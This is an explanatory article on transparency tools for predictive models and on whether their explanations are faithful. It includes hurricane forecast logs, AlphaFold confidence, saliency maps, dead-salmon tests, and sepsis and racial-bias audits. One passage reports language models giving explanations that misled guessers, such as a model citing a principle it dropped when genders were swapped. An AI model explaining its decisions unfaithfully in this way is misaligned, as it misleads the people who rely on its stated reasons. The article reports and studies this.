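# Transparency tools for predictive models and how far they can be trusted as explanations

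## Predictive models and the tools used to look inside them

A predictive model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input and returns a label, a value, the next piece of a text or the future state of some environment. Forecasters, doctors, biologists and engineers act on these outputs, but most of the models are far too large for anyone to follow by reading the numbers inside them. People instead use transparency tools, commonly prediction logs, uncertainty estimates, summaries of the latent state, saliency maps and attention maps. All of these tools produce output that a person can read, but it may not match what the model computes. Researchers call this match faithfulness.

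### What happens between input and output

Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored coefficients called weights, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear step (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions on the examples come close to the right answers. The numbers that the layers produce for a particular input are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same from one prediction to the next. "Latent state" is another name for the activations, or for whichever of them someone is studying.

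The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, which can be any number, including a negative one. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities. The probabilities for cat, dog and fox add up to 100% whatever the input, even if it is a photograph of a bicycle.

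Several tools rely on the gradient, which is the change in an output per small change in an input. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.02. The ratio is 2, and the gradient consists of such ratios for every pixel, in the limit of ever smaller changes. Software computes them all in one backward pass through the layers, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. Because the gradient describes only small changes, it may poorly predict how the score changes when someone blacks out the cat's whole ear.

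Language models first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. The model then uses a softmax function to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Many image models cut pictures into patches and treat each patch like a token. For example, a picture 224 pixels square yields 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. Both kinds of model usually depend on attention, a step in which each position receives a weighted average of information from other positions. A layer runs several of these steps, called heads, in parallel.

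### World models

World models are predictive models that forecast an environment, often under a given action, such as where a robot's arm will be after a particular push. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a simulated racing car to set out the parts that most later designs share. An encoder compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, called the latent state. A transition model took those numbers, the driver's action and a running memory of earlier steps, and predicted a probability distribution over the next 32 numbers. A decoder could turn any 32 numbers into a frame.

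Ha and Schmidhuber trained the encoder and decoder on 10,000 drives with random actions, then trained the transition model on the encoded drives, and then added a controller with only 867 parameters to steer the car. When the controller received only the encoded frame, the car averaged 632 points and wobbled off the track on sharper corners. Adding the transition model's memory raised the average to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. The researchers used the decoder, which played no part in steering, to redraw frames from the 32 numbers and check what information the controller had. The redrawn frames lost detail but kept the essentials of the scene.

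A world model can run without a decoder after training, and some never have one. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the transition model predicts the next latent state from the current state and the action, without access to the next image, so it can run many steps ahead without generating any images. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, says the decoder serves two purposes, "learning and interpretation". *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents software for inspecting world models of any design, and three of the nine designs it lists have no decoder. One of these is I-JEPA, which fills in missing parts of an image as latent states rather than pixels. Researchers can't simply turn its latent state back into an image to inspect it, so they have to build a separate tool to read it.

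A model can earn high reward even when its predictions are poor, which is a good reason to look inside it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three world models on three simple simulated tasks (a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a reaching arm), comparing the latent states each model predicted with those it encoded from the actual observations. Some models earned high reward with predictions that were already wrong after a few steps. For one of these, TD-MPC2, the researchers then removed the components that had been tuned for reward and planned with the transition model alone. Performance dropped sharply on the pendulum and cart tasks with pixel input. The other components had been compensating for a transition model that had not learned how a pendulum moves.

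### Five tools and the questions they seem to answer

| Tool | Question it seems to answer | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction log | What did the model predict? | Inputs and outputs |
| Uncertainty estimate | How sure is the model? | Outputs, sometimes activations |
| Latent-state summary | What does the model represent? | Activations |
| Saliency map | Which inputs mattered? | Usually gradients, sometimes only outputs for altered inputs |
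| Attention map | Where did the model look? | Attention weights |

The word "seem" is deliberate, because a model doesn't literally see anything and its sureness is a number that some procedure computes. A tool can therefore work as its maker designed it and still leave the question in the middle column unanswered.

Prediction logs help people who have to account for predictions later. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for eight points between 12 and 120 hours ahead, and keeps every forecast. If a sudden change forces a special advisory, the original forecast stays in the record. After the season, the staff compare the forecasts with their best reconstruction of what each storm did. For the 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average position errors of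 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours. The center first used AI-based models in real-time operations that season, after testing that its science officer describes in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The record showed that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. This comparison requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and the same arithmetic works for a physics simulation or a human forecaster.

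Software developers tend to check logs after something has gone wrong. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters who build systems out of several language models, participants valued step-by-step traces because they could find where an unexpected behaviour began. World models complicate this because an agent may act on a future that the model has only predicted. *DreamLedger* (2026) proposes a record that links each prediction to the decision that relied on it and to the actual outcome.

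AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, gives every amino acid a confidence score between 0 and 100. According to *pLDDT*, a course page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a score above 90 typically goes with an accurate backbone and accurate side chains, and a score above 70 with a correct backbone and some misplaced side chains. Biologists can therefore rely on the high-scoring core of a protein and treat the rest with suspicion. A score below 50 does not distinguish a region with no fixed shape in nature from one whose shape AlphaFold 2 lacks the information to predict. High scores can also mislead. For a protein called 4E-BP2, AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts a helical shape that the protein takes only when bound to its partner, and this bound structure was in the training data.

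Latent-state summaries are mostly a tool for researchers. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models with different designs, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang fitted probes, small models that read a chosen property off the latent state, and recovered the positions of objects and the score. Linear probes did nearly as well as more flexible ones. When Zhang shifted the latent states along the directions the probes had found, the models' predictions changed accordingly, which is evidence that the models use this information to make predictions. Other summaries are written in prose. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) presents natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, two techniques that translate activations into text, as very promising.

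Saliency maps have a broader set of users. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes one method, Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a tissue image that contributed to a model's classification. A pathologist can compare those regions with the ones they would have examined themselves. The wider family of attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its share in a prediction, is probably the most popular kind of explanation in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6% of them had used attribution, spread over 16 techniques. Their usual aims were to understand patterns in data, increase trust in the model and find bugs, while only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations.

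Attention maps are appealing for attention-based models because the model already computes the weights and they are easy to draw. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that these maps are especially common in language processing. Zhang used them on IRIS, which turns each game frame into tokens, and found that particular heads gave extra weight to tokens that overlapped with objects in the game. This finding helps a researcher studying how the model tracks a ball choose which heads to examine first.

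### Who can use which tool

Anyone who can send inputs to a model and store its outputs can keep a log and use attribution methods that alter the input and observe how the output changes. Reading gradients or activations requires the model's code and weights, so a hospital that buys predictions through a web service cannot get a Grad-CAM map unless the supplier provides one. Reading activations also slows the model. Challagundla and colleagues timed I-JEPA at about 203 milliseconds per step on its own, 227 with their recording points in place but idle, and 1,360 while saving every activation. They consider the idle version fast enough to leave running inside a control loop and reserve full recording for later analysis.

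Another distinction is between explaining a finished model and building one that people can read in the first place. In a medical points system, for example, age over 60 might add two points, high blood pressure might add one, and four points might trigger a referral. The rule is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from how the model works. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve the word "interpretable" for models of this sort, whose designers specify the decision logic and keep it small enough for a person to understand. They prefer such models where feasible, but they also point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model this way. Saliency maps, probes and readings of attention weights are all post hoc, meaning that people apply them to models that were not designed to be readable.

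Writers place different emphasis on the separation between a model and its post hoc explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* presents it as the attraction of post hoc methods, since developers keep an accurate black box and still recover some account of its reasoning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* more cautiously describes a post hoc explanation as "an output of the explanation method, not of the model". The more cautious description seems the better starting point, because an explanation method will produce output for any network it can run on, including one that has learned nothing.

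### Orderly pictures of models that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In a similar test, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random, and searched its activations for patterns that tracked whether a review was positive. Many patterns passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. Some of this is ordinary bad statistics, and the paper notes that the correlations disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Other cases are harder to dismiss because the result is well above chance, even though the same analysis does about as well on a randomised copy of the network.

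Attention maps can also look meaningful without explaining a model's predictions. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) found that they kept their linguistic structure under perturbations that should have exposed a false explanation, and that a method for reading semantic properties off a model scored highly even on random or corrupted features. Two tools can also produce conflicting results for the same model, and someone who used only one of them would not see the conflict. Challagundla and colleagues ranked the image patches behind I-JEPA's predictions by attention weight, then by integrated gradients, an attribution method. In three of the four layers they examined, the agreement between the rankings was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

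Of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Ease of implementation or good documentation guided 52.9% in choosing a method, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Yet about three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small and may lean towards people who like these tools, but it suggests that users can be satisfied with an explanation that nobody has compared with the model.

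## What makes an explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction that others had already drawn but many papers blurred. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. It can be either one without the other. For instance, developers might train a second network on explanations that people wrote. Its output would resemble a human explanation, but nothing in the training would tie that output to what the original model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be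 the worst kind to give this judge.

They also rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

### Accuracy, stability and usefulness

Accuracy is a property of the model, so an explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong. When a classifier calls a healthy lung diseased, a faithful explanation reports whatever led to the mistake. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of an accurate model isn't guaranteed to be true of the world. Suppose a model predicts storms very well from the number of boats in a harbour. A faithful explanation would name the boats, although boats do not cause storms. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation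 of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis about nature, but scientists need outside evidence to support it.

Stability means that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. An unstable method is suspect, but stability is only weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, a method that highlights the centre of every picture is perfectly stable but reveals nothing about the model.

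Usefulness is easy to confuse with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

In real experiments too, one of these qualities can improve while another gets worse. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several ways of training models to rely on the intended evidence. One method could make a model more robust when a misleading cue changed, while its explanations became worse at capturing its behaviour.

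### Two X-ray classifiers with the same record

Medical images contain many cues that are not signs of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 scans, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain.

Two classifiers could give identical outputs on every X-ray a hospital has stored, even though one uses the lesion and the other uses a marker that the hospital prints on films from the ward with the sickest patients. A saliency map of the second classifier is faithful if it highlights the marker, though a radiologist would think something had gone wrong. A map of the same classifier that highlights the lesion would be false, but radiologists would grade it higher because it looks right.

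*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with the areas that radiologists had outlined for 520 findings. The map's peak fell inside the outlined area for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with another. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside for 88.8%. These figures measure plausibility, which here means agreement with radiologists. A miss could mean that the map is an inaccurate picture of the model, or that the model relies on something outside the outline.

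The hospital's archive can't show which explanation is true, however large it grows. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that observations cannot distinguish between incompatible explanations that all imply them. Someone has to intervene, for example by painting over the marker or pasting it onto a healthy patient's film. The second classifier's output should then change while the first's stays about the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check be able to refute the explanation, and painting over the marker meets that requirement.

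### Behaviour and mechanism

Changing the input can distinguish these two classifiers, but it can't distinguish every pair. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program might add them one by one, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both methods give the right sum for any upper limit, so changing the limit would not show which one a program uses. The explanation "it adds the numbers one by one" would correctly predict every output of the second program but misdescribe how it works.

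An explanation can be faithful in two ways. It is faithful to behaviour if it correctly predicts how the outputs change under interventions, and faithful to mechanism if it names the steps the model computes. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews a similar disagreement among philosophers of science, some of whom accept a model as explanatory without any commitment about causes, while others require the causal mechanism.

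Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test of the behavioural kind. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then guessed what the first would answer for a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. Most of the cases were real records that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

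(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. Roughly 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five guessing models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

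Explanations of a network's mechanism are more informative than descriptions of its behaviour, but they depend on more assumptions. To test a claim about mechanism, researchers usually propose an algorithm and specify which activations represent each of its variables. They then change those activations, and if the output changes as the algorithm implies, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The result depends on how they translate between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which prevents this but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent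 networks that do not, though it reports no known case in a pretrained large language model.

### When either input would have been enough

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 drops it to 0. Whether the function "used" x₁ therefore depends on how we define "used".

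| Possible meaning of "x₁ was used" | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The output needed x₁ | Set x₁ to 0: output stays 1 | False |
| x₁ was enough by itself | Set x₂ to 0: output stays 1 | True |
| x₁ matters when x₂ is absent | With x₂ at 0, set x₁ to 0: output falls from 1 to 0 | True |
| The computation read x₁ | Inspect the program | Depends on the program |

In the last row, two programs can produce the same output by different mechanisms. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, one program could check x₁ first and stop as soon as it finds a 1, so at (1, 1) it would never read x₂. Another program could read both inputs and compare them. The two programs would give the same output for every input, so changing the inputs and observing the outputs could not distinguish them.

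Explanation methods must assign a number or label to each input, and researchers disagree about which is right. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructed pairs of features that were each sufficient alone, and counted an equal division of credit as the correct explanation. An equal split is fair, but when both features are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) treats any single input of 1 to such an "or" function as a complete reason for an output of 1, but requires all the inputs to explain an output of 0.

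Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because each measure tests a different claim. They trace the disagreement to explanations whose claims are left unstated. A highlighted word might mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. In their view, faithfulness is not fully defined until someone specifies the claim, and the explanation's intended use should guide that choice.

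A US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and the official commentary requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored. The commentary gives two example benchmarks for choosing the reasons. One is the average among all applicants, and the other is the average among those at or just above the passing score. The same applicant could receive different reasons under each. Explanations of image classifiers can also depend on the comparison. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that fur texture may explain why a model chose husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it chose dog over cat.

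Once it is clear what an explanation claims, its faithfulness can be measured in degrees. If the claim is about the model's behaviour, one could count the share of interventions whose results the explanation predicts. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for a graded measure because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only in one region of the input space. Scores from different tests are hard to compare, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still judge faithfulness through proxies with different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

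### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts its argument about how researchers should report findings from the premise that explanation methods give convincing results on networks with random weights. This has happened with saliency maps, probes, causal methods and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate concepts. A convincing result is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything, though the result may still be true. *PhysSAE* (2026) explains that an untrained network also computes many smooth functions of its input, so it can contain a concept that it didn't learn in training.

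The second premise is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same traces, meaning the activations and outputs that researchers record. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every sub-network, or circuit, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 different ways altogether.

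As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the ambiguity isn't confined to logic gates.

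Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, single out one value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to explanations. A researcher chooses a range of questions about the model (μ), a set of candidate explanations (E) and a measure of error (D). The expected error of a candidate e is

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

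The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest expected error. The paper's small example resembles the max function. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all reproduce the output without error. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them, and preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation that includes only B, because the model outputs 1 and that explanation predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that includes only A.

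From these premises the paper concludes that researchers should test a finding against stated alternatives and report its uncertainty. This goes beyond the original salmon study, whose title, as reported in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), calls it an argument for correcting for multiple comparisons. Researchers could not use such a correction to choose between A and B. The paper also calls non-identifiability the common root of the failures, which seems too strong. A probe that recovers word classes from a random network may have found information that is really there, and the mistake is to attribute that information to training.

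### What researchers would have to do

In practice, researchers would say which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which explanations they considered, and how much error remains with the best one. If several fit equally well, they would report all of them. They would repeat the analysis with other random seeds and datasets, and say whether their claim is about prediction, cause or mechanism.

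The proposed comparison with alternatives involves computing a score for the real model and for B altered copies, such as networks with random weights. The p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1). If none of 20 copies scores as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Several kinds of copy need no more than one pass through the network, so the comparison can require little computation.

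Choosing the copies to compare against takes more thought. *PhysSAE* studied networks trained to solve equations from physics, and compared them with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. Shuffling a concept's values across positions was useless as a comparison because it destroyed their smoothness, so every smooth concept passed easily. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two comparisons for directions in a model's activations. A random direction with typical geometry tests whether any ordinary direction would produce the effect, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone would. In the X-ray example, a map could beat a hundred random networks without showing whether the classifier relies on the lesion or the marker. The alternative explanation to state there is that the classifier relies on the marker, and removing the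 marker would test it.

Interpretability papers still rarely state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would make its causal claims identifiable. The papers tended to offer good validation scores instead. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, but a second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, supported the same conclusion.

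### Whether a useful explanation needs to be the only one

These requirements may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The results of Mayne and colleagues also support this view, since the best explanations, though imperfect, corrected about a third of the wrong guesses.

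*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly agrees, and exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. But it argues that a test of usefulness also needs comparisons, because without them it can produce false positives too. Mayne and colleagues made such a comparison between a model's own explanations and those written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger.

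The objection therefore holds when someone has measured an explanation's benefit against a fair comparison and claims only that benefit. But a useful explanation can still be false. "It reads the lesion" would predict the second X-ray classifier's output on every film in the archive. Doctors at that hospital could rely on this explanation for years, but it would fail once the hospital stopped printing the marker that the classifier actually uses.

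## Prediction logs

A prediction log records a model's inputs, outputs and version, and the time of each prediction. Someone may later add what actually happened, and people can then use the log to measure how often the model is wrong, and for whom. Staff who kept such a log would notice the X-ray classifier's errors rising after the hospital stopped printing its marker, but they couldn't learn why from the log alone.

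### What each entry should contain

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether loan applicants will default. A useful entry for one applicant would have eight fields.

| Field | Example | What people lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income, debts, years in job | The chance to rerun the case or find a typing error |
| Preprocessing | Blank income replaced by the average | The numbers that the model actually received |
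| Model version | 4.2 | A way to tell a new model from a new kind of applicant |
| Random seed | 71 | Exact reruns of a model that makes random choices |
| Score | 0.31 chance of default | How close the case was to the cut-off |
| Threshold | Refuse at 0.30 or above | The link between the score and the recommendation |
| Action | Clerk refused the loan | Whether anyone followed the recommendation |
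| Outcome | Repaid, defaulted or unknown | Any measure of accuracy |

Some organisations store a hash of the input to protect privacy. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice no other file does, so an auditor can use the hash to confirm that a copy matches the original. But nobody can rebuild a scan or a long document from its hash, so someone still has to keep the input.

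A version number has the same weakness if the lender deletes the old model. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore recommends recording the history of both models and datasets, so auditors can reproduce a system's earlier states. Logs for software agents that act on their own need more fields. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard under which the log of a critical action includes who approved it and with what parameters.

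### Error rates, drift and disputed cases

To calculate error rates, an analyst matches each prediction with its outcome and counts the hits, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears. Two common rates in medicine are sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

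Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how the inputs relate to the outcomes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* lists drift detection as one use of a log. An analyst can compare this month's inputs and scores with last year's immediately, but must wait for outcomes to learn whether accuracy has changed. Suppose the error rate rises from 8% to 11%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with 1,000 predictions in each period, but it easily could with 100. The version field can rule out a software update as the cause, but it can't distinguish a recession from a new advertising campaign that attracts riskier applicants.

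Analysts can also calculate the same rates separately for men and women, or for different hospitals. This requires a record of each person's group, which many logs lack. Groups may differ in how often the outcome occurs, so it helps to check whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group.

Replay is useful when someone disputes a single decision. An investigator retrieves the input, applies the recorded preprocessing, runs the recorded version with the recorded seed and checks that the score matches. If it doesn't, the record is wrong or incomplete, or the hardware rounded some numbers differently. If it does, the investigator can examine each stage. They might find that the applicant earned 34,000 a year but a clerk typed 3,400, or that the income was correct and the score was below the threshold for refusal, but the clerk refused the loan anyway. The investigator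 can find a mistake in the data, the preprocessing, the threshold or the human decision without knowing how the model works.

### Comparing predicted futures with real ones

A world model predicts a trajectory, so its log should include the starting state, the planned actions and the predicted state at every step. Suppose a robot's model predicts that a cup will be 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the edge of a table after one, two and three pushes, and the cup ends up at 10, 19 and 24. The errors are 0, 1 and 6 centimetres. Averaging them would hide that the model is reliable for one step and poor at three, so analysts report the error separately for each horizon, as the US National Hurricane Center does for its forecasts.

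But the prediction was conditional on the three pushes. Many agents replan after every step and carry out only the first action of each plan, so the later predictions describe a future that the agent never tried to bring about. An evaluator can correct for this by giving the model the logged starting state and the actions the robot actually took, then comparing the new prediction with what happened.

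Prediction errors are harder to interpret when a model predicts latent states rather than images. An analyst can encode the real observations and measure their distance from the predictions, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did, but a distance of 0.4 between two latent states has no obvious meaning. An encoder that turned every scene into the same numbers would give an error of zero. It helps to compare the model with a trivial forecast, such as "nothing moves", and to check predictions of something physical, such as a cup's position.

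### An audit of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals want early warning of it. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Such models are fairly readable, but Epic kept this one proprietary. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News.

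Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported a substantially higher AUC. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the model's sensitivity in this audit as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%. At those rates, about 70 patients in every 1,000 stays would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

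The researchers didn't need the model's coefficients for this, but they did need a definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Someone has therefore chosen what counts as the "outcome" in a log, and a different choice can change the error rate.

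The audit did not establish why the model did badly. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list reasons that may have contributed, including the billing-code labels and the use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model's score may partly reflect that suspicion. Someone would have to rescore the patients without the antibiotics field or retrain the model to find out how much that mattered.

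The same study tested Epic's second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The old model kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so logs that recorded only "alert" or "no alert" would have been very hard to compare between hospitals.

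The result also depends on how analysts count. At the University of Michigan, 13% of the patients whom the new model flagged at that threshold developed sepsis. When the researchers counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was 2%. Both figures are correct, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to one alert needs the second, while a manager deciding whom to put on a watchlist needs the first.

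### A risk score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is an audit of a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

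Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predictions and outcomes were enough to establish this gap, but many mechanisms could have produced it. The researchers could identify the cause because they also knew that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care rather than illness. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. A score that predicted cost well would therefore understate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues say that outsiders who lack the training data, objective and method can only guess at the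 mechanism behind such a disparity.

Explaining why the costs differed requires evidence from outside the model. The researchers attribute the difference to unequal access to care. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that different causal processes can produce identical data, so telling them apart requires experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions.

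### The applicants who never got a loan

In both audits the researchers could look up what happened to patients whether or not the model had flagged them. Lenders usually can't do the same for applicants they reject. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 600, and 60 of those default, a rate of 10%. The other 400 never had a loan to repay, so the log has no outcomes for them.

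| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Default rate if everyone had received a loan | Refused applicants who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 6% | 400 |
| 80 of 400 | 14% | 320 |
| 400 of 400 | 46% | 0 |

Every row is consistent with the log. The lender may have turned away 400 good customers or none, and processing another million applications in the same way would not reveal how many. The lender could estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar records. This assumes that the two groups are alike in everything the record leaves out, which is doubtful if clerks refused people for reasons they didn't write down.

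A more reliable option is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender approved 40 of the 400 and 12 defaulted, the estimated default rate among the refused would be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The rate for all 1,000 applicants would then be about 18%, and probably between 12% and 24%. The lender would lose money on some of these extra loans.

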